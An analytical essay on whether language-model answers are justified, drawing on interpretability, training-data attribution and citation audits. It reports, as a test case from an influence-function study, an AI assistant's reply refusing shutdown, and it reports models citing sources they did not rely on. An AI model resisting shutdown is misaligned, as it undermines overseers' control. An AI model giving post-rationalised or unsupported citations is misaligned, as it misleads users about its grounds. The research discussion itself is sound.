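If two of four equally likely images of handwritten digits show a 3, the odds that the image shows a 3 are 1 to 1. A neuron with an activation of 2 on both 3s and 0 on the other images changes the odds to e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the strength is ½ × 2 = 1. A negative strength means that the neuron's activation is evidence against the claim. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors together.

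They first tried this on a small image classifier, using 1,024 labelled digits. Neurons in later layers gave stronger evidence for or against particular digits than neurons in earlier ones. To test these results, they took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in one layer that gave the strongest evidence against it, and pushed those neurons far from their usual values. For every digit except 1, this changed the classifier's answer every time. Making it output one particular wrong digit was harder and worked about 60% of the time for most digits.

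They also looked for neurons associated with positive or negative opinions in film reviews, in a language model with half a billion weights. Changing ten neurons switched correct "positive" answers to "negative" in 97.9% of cases, and correct "negative" answers to "positive" in 98.6%. These figures are high, but the neurons were in the last layer, which feeds directly into the choice of the next token.

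Training can also strengthen a network's reasons in this sense. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a digit classifier so that each output neuron gave a strong reason for its own digit. It was no more accurate than an ordinary classifier on clean images, but it did better on images with noise designed to fool it. At a moderate level of noise, it classified 78.6% correctly, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary one. They also trained a network to predict people's incomes from census data, so that its output gave an equally strong reason to think a person had a high income whether that person belonged to the favoured or the disadvantaged sex. This improved some measures of fairness without reducing accuracy.

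It is unclear whether "reason" here means a consideration that counts in favour of a claim. The formula measures how a neuron's activity lines up with labels that people or other programs have supplied. If every 3 in the sample had a smudge in one corner, a neuron that responded only to smudges would count as a strong reason for "this is a 3". Leitgeb's axioms describe how reasons combine and how they change probabilities, but treating a neuron's activations as reasons is a further assumption that the axioms don't establish. Hornischer and Leitgeb partly check this assumption by testing whether the network's internal groupings match the true labels, but those labels come from outside the network, and they supply the normative standard.

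### Can a model report its own computation?

Tracing takes experts a long time, so it would help if models could describe their own workings. Sarkar argued that a model's explanation comes from outside the process it describes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to change this by training. They used existing interpretability tools to establish facts about Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and trained several models to state them. The facts covered what a given feature responds to, how the output changes when researchers replace an internal state, and how the answer changes when they remove part of the prompt, such as a hint.

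The table gives results for the first kind. The middle column scores how closely the descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions, out of 100. The last column is for descriptions of whole internal states, which the models hadn't trained on. It shows how well the descriptions predicted where in a text those states would be strong, as a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Source of the description | New features | Whole internal states |
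|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Copying the most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Training helped a great deal with the features. The trained Llama-3.1-8B also beat a much larger relative and an unrelated model of the same size, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, described the original Llama-3.1-8B equally well, so similarity to the model under study may matter more than being that model. The trained Llama-3.1-8B wasn't strictly describing itself either, since it was describing the original model and training had changed it.

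The descriptions can be only as good as the tools that supplied the training examples. They also describe what caused an answer, not whether the cause was a good reason for it. If a model's description truthfully included "removing the hint would change my answer", the user would have a useful warning but would still have to work out that the hint was a bad reason.

Without any special training, models can already put some of their internal states into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find these states, which they call the Jacobian lens. It asks how a small change in an internal state would affect what the model is likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

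J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the internal state at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. They average over a thousand prompts, so the result reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say, whatever the prompt. Applied to a particular state, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

The words the lens shows often name something in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. They also replaced the concept of Spanish with the concept of French after the model had been reading a Spanish passage. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

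In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues note that these states account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. According to Anthropic, the states contribute little to fluent speech or the recall of simple facts, but the model loses its more complex reasoning without them. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with people, who can report slow, deliberate reasoning fairly well but often invent explanations for the rest of their thinking. They think the addition case may be an example of a model inventing an explanation in the same way, though they say the evidence isn't yet sufficient.

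Internalists tie justification to reflection. If the closest thing to reflection in a model is the ability to put a state into words, an internalist could find support in the model for some answers it reasons out, but much less for those it recalls. An externalist could count the recalled answers as justified too, provided that recall usually gives true answers. Even for reasoned answers, the lens shows less than an internalist would want. If it showed "bleeding" while the model answered the question about ibuprofen, that might mean only that bleeding was part of the topic.

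The lens may be more useful for finding defeaters. When the researchers gave the model fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud", which the model didn't always write. A user who read only an answer based on those results would not know that anything was wrong.

### Causes and good grounds

We judged each of these mechanisms by facts outside it. Geography shows that Texas is the right step between Dallas and Austin, and arithmetic shows that the two paths lead to the right sum. The graph of the false citation explains that answer just as well as the other graph explains "Austin". The main objection to looking for justification inside a model is that even a complete account of what caused an answer gives only explanatory reasons, so we need a standard from outside the mechanism to call it good.

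The objection is right that we need a standard, but we often have one. We know from arithmetic which methods of addition are sound, but only evidence about the model can show whether it uses one of them. Suppose that researchers have checked 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the model got them all right. If they also know that the model combines the sum's last digit with an estimate of the sum, they have a reason to expect the 9,800 unchecked answers to be right, and they know that a mistake would most likely come from a bad estimate.

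An answer loses support when we learn that a bad mechanism produced it. Once we know that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, its output of 0.8 is no longer evidence of the cosine's value. This discovery is an undercutting defeater, and it also gives us a reason to doubt the model's other hard calculations whenever a user has suggested a result.

Both inferences depend on how much of the computation the researchers have found. For almost every prompt Lindsey and colleagues studied, the model used several mechanisms in parallel. It took a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but it also reached Austin by a sound route, so the shortcut alone doesn't undermine the answer's justification. Researchers who find a sound route still can't conclude that an answer is justified if their graph missed a mechanism that could override it.

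### How far the causal claims reach

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments establish. They use a ladder of three kinds of causal question, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Does a feature's activity go together with the answer?
- Does changing the feature change the answers, on average, over a set of prompts?
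- For this particular prompt, would the answer have been different if the feature had been different?

Evidence for a weak claim about a model's features doesn't establish a stronger one. A feature might correlate with an answer only because something earlier in the computation produces both. Even if activating a set of features is enough to change the output, the model may not need them to produce that output, since other computations might also produce it. Other sets might also fit the evidence, and this one might act differently on new prompts.

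In a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to the young field's loose vocabulary than to its findings. Words such as "encodes" or "the circuit" suggest that a mechanism is necessary or unique when nobody has tested whether it is.

The third question seems easier to answer for a model than for a person, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one feature changed, but their choice of what else to hold fixed can reverse the result. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, the model began to answer a dangerous request and then refused at the start of a new sentence. The researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence. The model still refused, in different words, when they froze the attention patterns, but it kept answering when they let those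 patterns change. So there is no single answer to whether the model would have refused without those features.

The claim about ibuprofen would need evidence on the third rung. The patient wants to know whether the risk of bleeding led to this "no", and he can't learn that from an average over many drug questions. But the pharmacy has to decide about thousands of future questions, so an average would serve it well if the tested questions resembled the ones that customers ask.

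### Behaviour or internals

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers who want to know when to trust a model should start with how it behaves in many different situations. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience. Nobody who studied an ostrich feather on its own would discover flight. A researcher has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute.

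They mainly criticize the search for beliefs inside models. They point out that a person can accept a claim without believing it. A builder who doubts that a wall is weak may still treat it as weak when he decides where to stand. We can tell whether he believes it or only accepts it by seeing if he treats the wall differently when less is at stake. A probe that finds a representation of "the wall is weak" can't show whether the model believes the claim or only accepts it. The results also depend on which categories researchers look for. In the model trained on Othello moves, looking for black and white pieces gave very different results from looking for "my" pieces and "yours".

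Friedman and Duede suggest treating a model's conversations as its environment and varying them systematically by changing the type of request, the earlier conversation, the tools it can use, or its training. They agree that studying a model's internals is worthwhile but deny that it provides the largest part of the explanation.

Their argument concerns mental states, and only part of it carries over to justification. A mechanism's value does depend on where the model uses it, as the rabbit and the cosine show. But behaviour can fail to separate a good method from a bad one when the two agree on every case anyone has tried. A program that calls a number prime unless it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, not counting the number itself as a divisor, is right about every number from 2 to 48. Someone who tested it only on those numbers would have no reason to doubt it, but someone who had seen how it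 worked would try 49, which it wrongly calls prime because it never checks 7.

Graphs could help the pharmacy in the same way. If researchers found that the chatbot's "no" depended only on the word "warfarin" and not on the other medicine, the pharmacy would know to ask the chatbot about paracetamol next.

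## Can the training data supply the justification?

The attribution graph for "Austin" did not show whether the model had good grounds for linking Texas to Austin. The model learned the link from text, so perhaps the text can justify it.

A pharmacy student who reads in a good textbook that people on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen is justified in believing it, even though she has run no trials herself. Most people would say she is still justified ten years later, when she has forgotten which book it was. In an essay on how language models give truthful answers, Owain Evans similarly notes that many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem, though few have worked through the proof. He suspects that a model answering without a chain of thought usually repeats an answer from human texts such as Wikipedia rather than weighing the evidence itself. If those texts are good, they might support the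 model's answer as the textbook supports the student's belief.

A text can justify an answer only if it supports the answer and the answer came from it. To apply this to a model, researchers have to find the text that an answer came from.

### Estimating the influence of a document

Retraining a large model without one document, to see what changes, costs far too much. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated the result instead. They used influence functions, a technique from statistics that predicts how a small change in the training data would change a trained model:

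influence of z on q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training document, and q is a question together with the model's answer. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(q) lists how fast the loss on q would change if each weight increased slightly, and ∇L(z) does the same for z. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, moving a weight would make the model worse at many other documents, so one more document can't move it far. Multiplying by the inverse of H therefore reduces the document's estimated effect where the curve is sharp.

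Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and always predicts that the next number will be θ. Its loss on a number z is (θ − z)². The 100 numbers in its training data average 4, so training sets θ to 4. To estimate how adding the number 8 to the training data would affect the loss on 7, we need three quantities:

- the gradient for the query, 2 × (4 − 7) = −6;
- the gradient for the new number, 2 × (4 − 8) = −8;
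- the Hessian, which is 2.

The influence is −(−6) × ½ × (−8) = −24. One extra number among 100 has a weight of 1/100, so the predicted change in the loss is −0.24. Retraining would move θ to 408/101, or about 4.04, and the loss on 7 would fall from 9 to about 8.76. The estimate is nearly right, and it required no retraining. Researchers usually reverse the sign so that documents that make the answer more likely get positive scores.

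Influence functions are much harder to compute for a real model. For a model with 52 billion weights, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, the Hessian would have 52 billion rows and columns, so they had to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights, but developers usually stop before that, and many settings may be equally good. Earlier studies had found that influence functions are poor predictors of what happens when modern networks are actually retrained. Grosse and colleagues therefore use them instead to estimate how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it towards a document while keeping it close to what it was. That doesn't show how the model originally learned the answer.

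Researchers disagree about how well influence functions work on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most settings, partly because a model's weights can change without changing its behaviour. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed documents chosen by their influence scores from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. The scores therefore seem to carry some information about groups of documents, but the score of any one document is weak evidence.

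### Many small influences

Grosse and colleagues found that a typical answer came from a great many texts. They estimated that adding a second copy of a passage would rarely raise the answer's probability by more than about a tenth (an influence score of 0.1). But the influence wasn't evenly spread. In a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question.

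In one test, the researchers used a reply in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer tells the crew that it enjoys working with human beings. The novel may help explain the refusal's wording, but a fictional computer's feelings are no evidence that the assistant enjoys anything. Both models were smaller than the one behind the assistant, so different passages may have influenced the assistant itself.

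The models also seemed to learn less from a sentence than a person would. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. The pharmacy student, by contrast, can read "avoid ibuprofen if you take warfarin" and answer a question that starts from either drug.

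### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues asked whether models use their training text differently for facts and for reasoning. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two Command R models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 35 billion. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million training documents by influence, then searched the top 500 for the answer.

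The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 7.4% of its mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues think the factual figure was lower only because the larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

The documents contained steps for many of the arithmetic questions, but the models had apparently made little use of them. A partial search found such steps in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 questions. For the question (7 − 4) × 7, for example, a document containing "7 − 4 = 3" would have counted.

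The influential documents tended to show how to do a similar calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included the method, as a formula or code, for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever the numbers were. This mostly didn't happen with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

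The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. If so, the conclusion would be wrong. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for something as common as subtracting and multiplying small numbers, and they are probably right. They also left out the fine-tuning data, as Grosse and colleagues had done.

Later experiments provide indirect support. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved their later learning of ordinary language, code or mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of such data improved particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning. These experiments changed the training, so they don't depend on influence estimates.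 They show that models can learn procedures from data that state no facts about the world. But they used artificial sequences rather than web pages and textbooks, so they don't show that Cohere's models learned about slopes that way.

If Ruis and colleagues are right, the inheritance argument works differently for the two kinds of question. A document that gives the year a library opened can support a model's whole answer, but one that gives the formula for a slope supports only the method. A model can use the formula to work out that the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) is (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3, even if no document contains those numbers. But it can also learn the right formula and still subtract wrongly, so someone has to check the working.

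### Matching the words

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. This is possible with the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it trains them on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches trillions of training tokens for text that matches a model's output.

The search relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range where it could be, which takes only about 40 steps even with a trillion positions. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It then uses BM25, a standard search formula, to rank the documents that contain them. BM25 favours documents that share many words with the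 query, especially rare words.

Finding an answer's words in the training data doesn't show that they affected the answer. The phrase "increases the risk of bleeding", for example, must appear on thousands of pages about dozens of drugs. Worledge and colleagues suggest that showing a model has memorised a passage could require both an exact match and a high influence score.

OLMoTrace can also miss a source that differs from the model's answer only in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code in which variables and other names had been changed. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, every new name broke the match, and OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source. The same problem arises in prose,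 where a model's paraphrase of the NHS page on warfarin might share only short, common phrases with the original.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decisions were presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for much of the difference. But a match for a decision would tell us very little, because a one-word answer such as "no" appears in a very large number of training documents.

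### Training a model to name its sources

Developers could instead prepare the training data so that answers can be traced to their sources. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that trace an answer afterwards from methods that put identifying marks in the training data. In source-aware training, proposed in 2024, the model learns to name the documents behind its answers. For example, an NHS page on warfarin might carry an identifier that the model would give when it answered a question about the drug.

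Models without such training are bad at this. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which an early ChatGPT gave right or partly right answers about half the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed. A fixed list of identifiers would make it easy to reject a source that doesn't exist.

It would be harder to tell whether the model had named the right training document. Pang and colleagues say that marks in the training data allow "deterministic traceability", but an identifier that a model writes is a prediction like the rest of its output. The model might learn that questions about medicines usually go with NHS identifiers and give one even when its answer came from a forum. Someone would have to test the identifier like any other stated reason, for example by retraining a small model without the named document. Even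 a wrong identifier could be useful if it led the user to a page that supported the answer.

### Influential text and supporting text

An influence score would be a reasonable guide to justification if the documents that influence an answer were also the ones that support it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages from the web and asked it to complete sentences such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". For 5,415 facts, they searched all the passages in three ways.

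BM25 looked for shared words, and a program called Gecko for similar meaning. The third method, TrackStar, estimated influence. It computes a gradient for each passage and for the question, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, and compares their directions. It ignores the gradients' size because long, irrelevant passages would otherwise dominate the results.

The researchers then scored the methods in two ways. The first score measures how high each method ranked a passage that states the fact. If the first such passage is in third place, the method gets 1/3 for that fact, and the score is the average over all the facts. For the second, they gave the finished model one more training step on each of the top ten passages separately, and averaged how much the probability of the right answer rose.

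| Search method | Ranking of passages that state the fact | Rise in the probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more than twice as much. Poor searching doesn't fully explain the difference. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, training on those already known to state each fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

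One of the facts was that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The model got this right, but the most influential passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have no information about the person and guess from associations between names and nationalities. If so, the answer was right by luck. Somebody could find a biography of Shumye that supports the answer, but the model's answer wouldn't rest on it, just as the lawyer's belief didn't rest on his proof.

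The texts that most influenced an answer may therefore not be the ones that support it. This is the main difficulty for the inheritance argument, which needs the same text to both influence and support the answer. But for three reasons, the results don't show that models usually learn facts from irrelevant text.

The extra training step measures what a passage would add now, not what the model first learned from it. If the model learned early on that Munich is in Germany, training it on another sentence with that fact will hardly change it. Chang and colleagues think this may be why the most common facts had fewer supporting passages among the most influential ones.

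A passage can also support an answer without stating it. When the researchers asked for a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. That is a fairly good reason to answer "Dutch", but the passage didn't count as stating the fact.

The text that influenced the model's answers overlapped considerably with the text that stated the facts. For about half the facts, at least one of the ten passages TrackStar ranked highest, out of 365 million, stated the fact. The overlap grew as models got larger and trained for longer. Today's leading models are much larger than the one in this study, so they may rely more on text that states the facts, but the trend comes from only three models, the smallest of which had 154 million weights. Chang and colleagues don't expect the two kinds of text to become identical.

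Tracing can also sometimes vindicate an answer. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong according to the answer key, but for 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were correct. Ricky Gervais, for example, is both an actor and a comedian, but the model's answer of "actor" was counted as wrong because the key listed him as a comedian.

### Copies, errors and lost sources

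A critic could argue that an answer isn't justified just because it came from text that states it. People write false things, and Li, Sun and colleagues point out that learning to predict the next word doesn't involve checking whether the text is true.

One error in Chang and colleagues' study shows how repetition can mislead a model. When asked what language the word "Présent" is in, the model answered English. One of the most influential passages was a page that repeatedly said an entry was only available in English and other languages. The page had nothing to do with the word, but it may have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages.

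Even relevant repetition may add no evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of 11 websites has a 70% chance of giving the right one. If they reached their answers independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten copied the eleventh, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. In either case, the training data would repeat the same answer, and a model trained on all 11 pages might be equally confident in it.

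We normally trust a claim because of its connection to evidence, reasoning, experience or testimony. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that training compresses text, keeping the patterns that recur but losing the connection between each claim and the evidence for it. A model can therefore produce claims that look well supported but aren't. Kelly thinks this is built into how such systems work, and that better prediction cannot fix it.

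But the pharmacy student has also lost the connection, since she no longer remembers the book. Her belief still seems justified, because she had good reason to trust the book when she read it and her memory has kept the belief intact. The more important difference between her and the model is how they learned. She would have been suspicious of a forum post that contradicted her textbook, whereas the first stage of training uses the same procedure to fit a model's weights to both. Developers can exclude bad sources beforehand, but nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand.

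### Can training favour reliable sources?

Evans replies to part of this. Developers later train models to give truthful answers, and he thinks this training makes the models rely more on text that resembles the sources of truthful answers. If answers written like an encyclopedia tend to earn higher ratings than answers written like a gossip site, the model will draw more on what it learned from encyclopedias. He also thinks that models combine many sources, roughly as a vote does, and can be more accurate than most of the people who wrote them. On this view, a mixture of good and bad sources need not be a problem, because training changes how much each kind counts.

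He describes these as quick takes and reports no experiments. He also says the comparison with voting is too simple, since models can solve elementary mathematics problems they have never seen. Something like it is still plausible, because models answer a wide range of questions better than a typical web page would.

The reply works only where the sources are mostly right or the raters can recognise the truth. Evans says that aggregation fails when nearly everyone is wrong in the same way. If each of the 11 independent websites had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 25% of the time, less often than a single site. Raters might correct this, but they often share the mistakes of the people who wrote the text.

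A text can also resemble a reliable source without being one. The handbook with the misprint about vitamin K looked dependable because the rest of it was dependable. A supplement company can write in the style of a medical journal, and a model that learned to favour careful prose and technical terms would give weight to the company's claims too.

Where the reply succeeds, it changes the inheritance argument. The student can defend her belief by citing a good textbook, but the user of a model would have to say that training tends to give true text more weight than false text. One good document in the training data doesn't establish that claim, because it is about the reliability of the training process. The user would need to know how often the resulting answers are right.

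### What closed training data rules out

The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the text they train on, so people who use these models can't apply any of these methods. Matching needs the training data, and influence functions need the weights as well. Other developers release a model's weights but not its data, which isn't enough for either method. Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's private data because several of them worked there. They published their questions, the models' answers and some of the documents, but outsiders can't repeat the full ranking.

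The patient on warfarin can still check the answer against the NHS page, but he can't find out whether that page or others like it influenced the model's answer. Not knowing the sources is a bigger problem for the pharmacy. If it could see that the answers about common painkillers came from medical references and those about herbal remedies came from the sellers' websites, it would know to check the herbal remedy answers first.

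Closed data also makes it harder to judge how much weight to give agreement between models. Suppose the patient asks a second chatbot, which also says no. Its agreement is some extra reason to believe the answer if the two models learned it from different sources, but almost none if both learned it from copies of the same page. Because the data is closed, the patient can't tell which happened.

The same uncertainty affects tests. A model that solves a well-known puzzle may have worked it out or may have trained on the solution. Only someone who can search the training data can rule out the second possibility, and even they can miss a reworded copy. The pharmacy could reduce the problem by writing new questions, which at least would not have been in the training data.

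## Do citations to outside sources justify an answer?

When a patient asks about warfarin, a chatbot connected to a search engine can put a link to the NHS page beside its answer. If he opens the link and the page supports the answer, he has a good reason to accept it. By contrast, outsiders can't find out which training documents a closed model's information about warfarin came from.

### From question to citation

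Retrieval-augmented generation takes several steps, and an answer can lose the support of its sources at any of them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a typical system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens. For each question, the BM25 search formula picked 30 passages, a second program reordered them, and the best five went to Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer, and then rewrote it with citations.

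If the pharmacy set up its chatbot like this, the search could miss the NHS page on warfarin and return five passages about something else. It could also find the page but return only half the advice, if the warning against ibuprofen ended one passage and the exception for a doctor's approval began the next. Even with the right passage, the model could misread it or answer from its training instead. Or it could answer correctly but cite the wrong passage.

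"Deep research" systems run many searches and write long reports. They often divide the work among several models, called agents, which creates more places for mistakes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes how to find which agent introduced a mistake, by sampling sentences from every agent and checking each one.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them.

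Suppose the chatbot gives the patient four sentences with five citations. The first sentence tells him not to take ibuprofen without asking a doctor, and both of its citations support it. The next two sentences each have one citation that supports them. The last sentence says that he can take as much paracetamol as he likes, and cites a page that doesn't mention doses. Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations support their statement, so precision is 80%.

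A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but its precision would be terrible. It could get perfect precision by citing one page for one obvious sentence and leaving the rest of the answer without citations. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the two measures in a single score:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the patient's answer, this is 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / 1.55, or about 0.77. The score treats all statements alike, although only the one about paracetamol could hurt him.

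Some citations support only part of a statement. If a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, one cited page might support the claim about heart health and another the claim about cholesterol. Liu and colleagues count both citations as supporting, because the two together support the whole sentence. They also expect a citation for every statement about the world, even an obvious one.

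In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Thirty-four people graded the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96), though with only four engines, that figure may not mean much. They suggest that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the answers less useful.

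### Audits in 2026

The links in language models' answers now nearly always work, but the linked pages often don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research queries. A program checked whether each link opened. A language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments to calibrate it. The table shows some of the results.

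| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer versions weren't always better. The cited page supported the claim less often for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2, and less often for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Claude Opus 4.5. Support also fell when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models had too much information to combine accurately.

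The counting method may explain part of this. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence earlier in the passage. The citation might have belonged only to the last sentence, and longer reports probably contain more such passages. The judge also failed a claim if it was unclear whether the page supported the claim.

Another test produced much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 difficult research tasks. The cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from the same set. They tested different systems, but newer models seem unlikely to have become so much worse at citing, so a good part of the gap probably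 comes from differences in grading.

In medicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a check of 4,649 citations made by three models, all with identifiers that led to a real publication or trial. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Another grader put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, and both graders appear to have been language models. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, some of the partial support would count, so precision would be between 37% and 84%. The models were also answering unsolved research questions, for which a fully supporting paper may not exist, whereas a source for the patient's question about ibuprofen is much easier to find.

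### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation may support a statement without showing where the statement came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped to cause it. In their example, a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage in its input that states this. The citation is correct, but the model could have answered from memory and then looked for a matching passage, which they call post-rationalisation.

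By their definition, a faithful citation must also be correct. It is clearer to treat faithfulness and correctness separately, because a model can rely on a passage it has misread.

Researchers tested for post-rationalisation by adding a short phrase from a model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asking the question again. A model that cites passages for their meaning should ignore the addition. When the new answer repeated the original statement, Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was random.

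In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article was still in its input.

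This happened with 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and with 2.9% on a set based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan also worked out how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words. It never would have for relevant passages that it hadn't cited before, so the added words caused the change. Khan and Bhuyan's rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues, perhaps partly because they counted every statement, while Wallat and colleagues left out those that didn't reappear.

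They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for right answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original, and one was about three percentage points worse on the web text. The test could have missed an improvement of less than about seven points. But there was little reason to expect an improvement, because the agents' training didn't reward them for citing the passage they had used.

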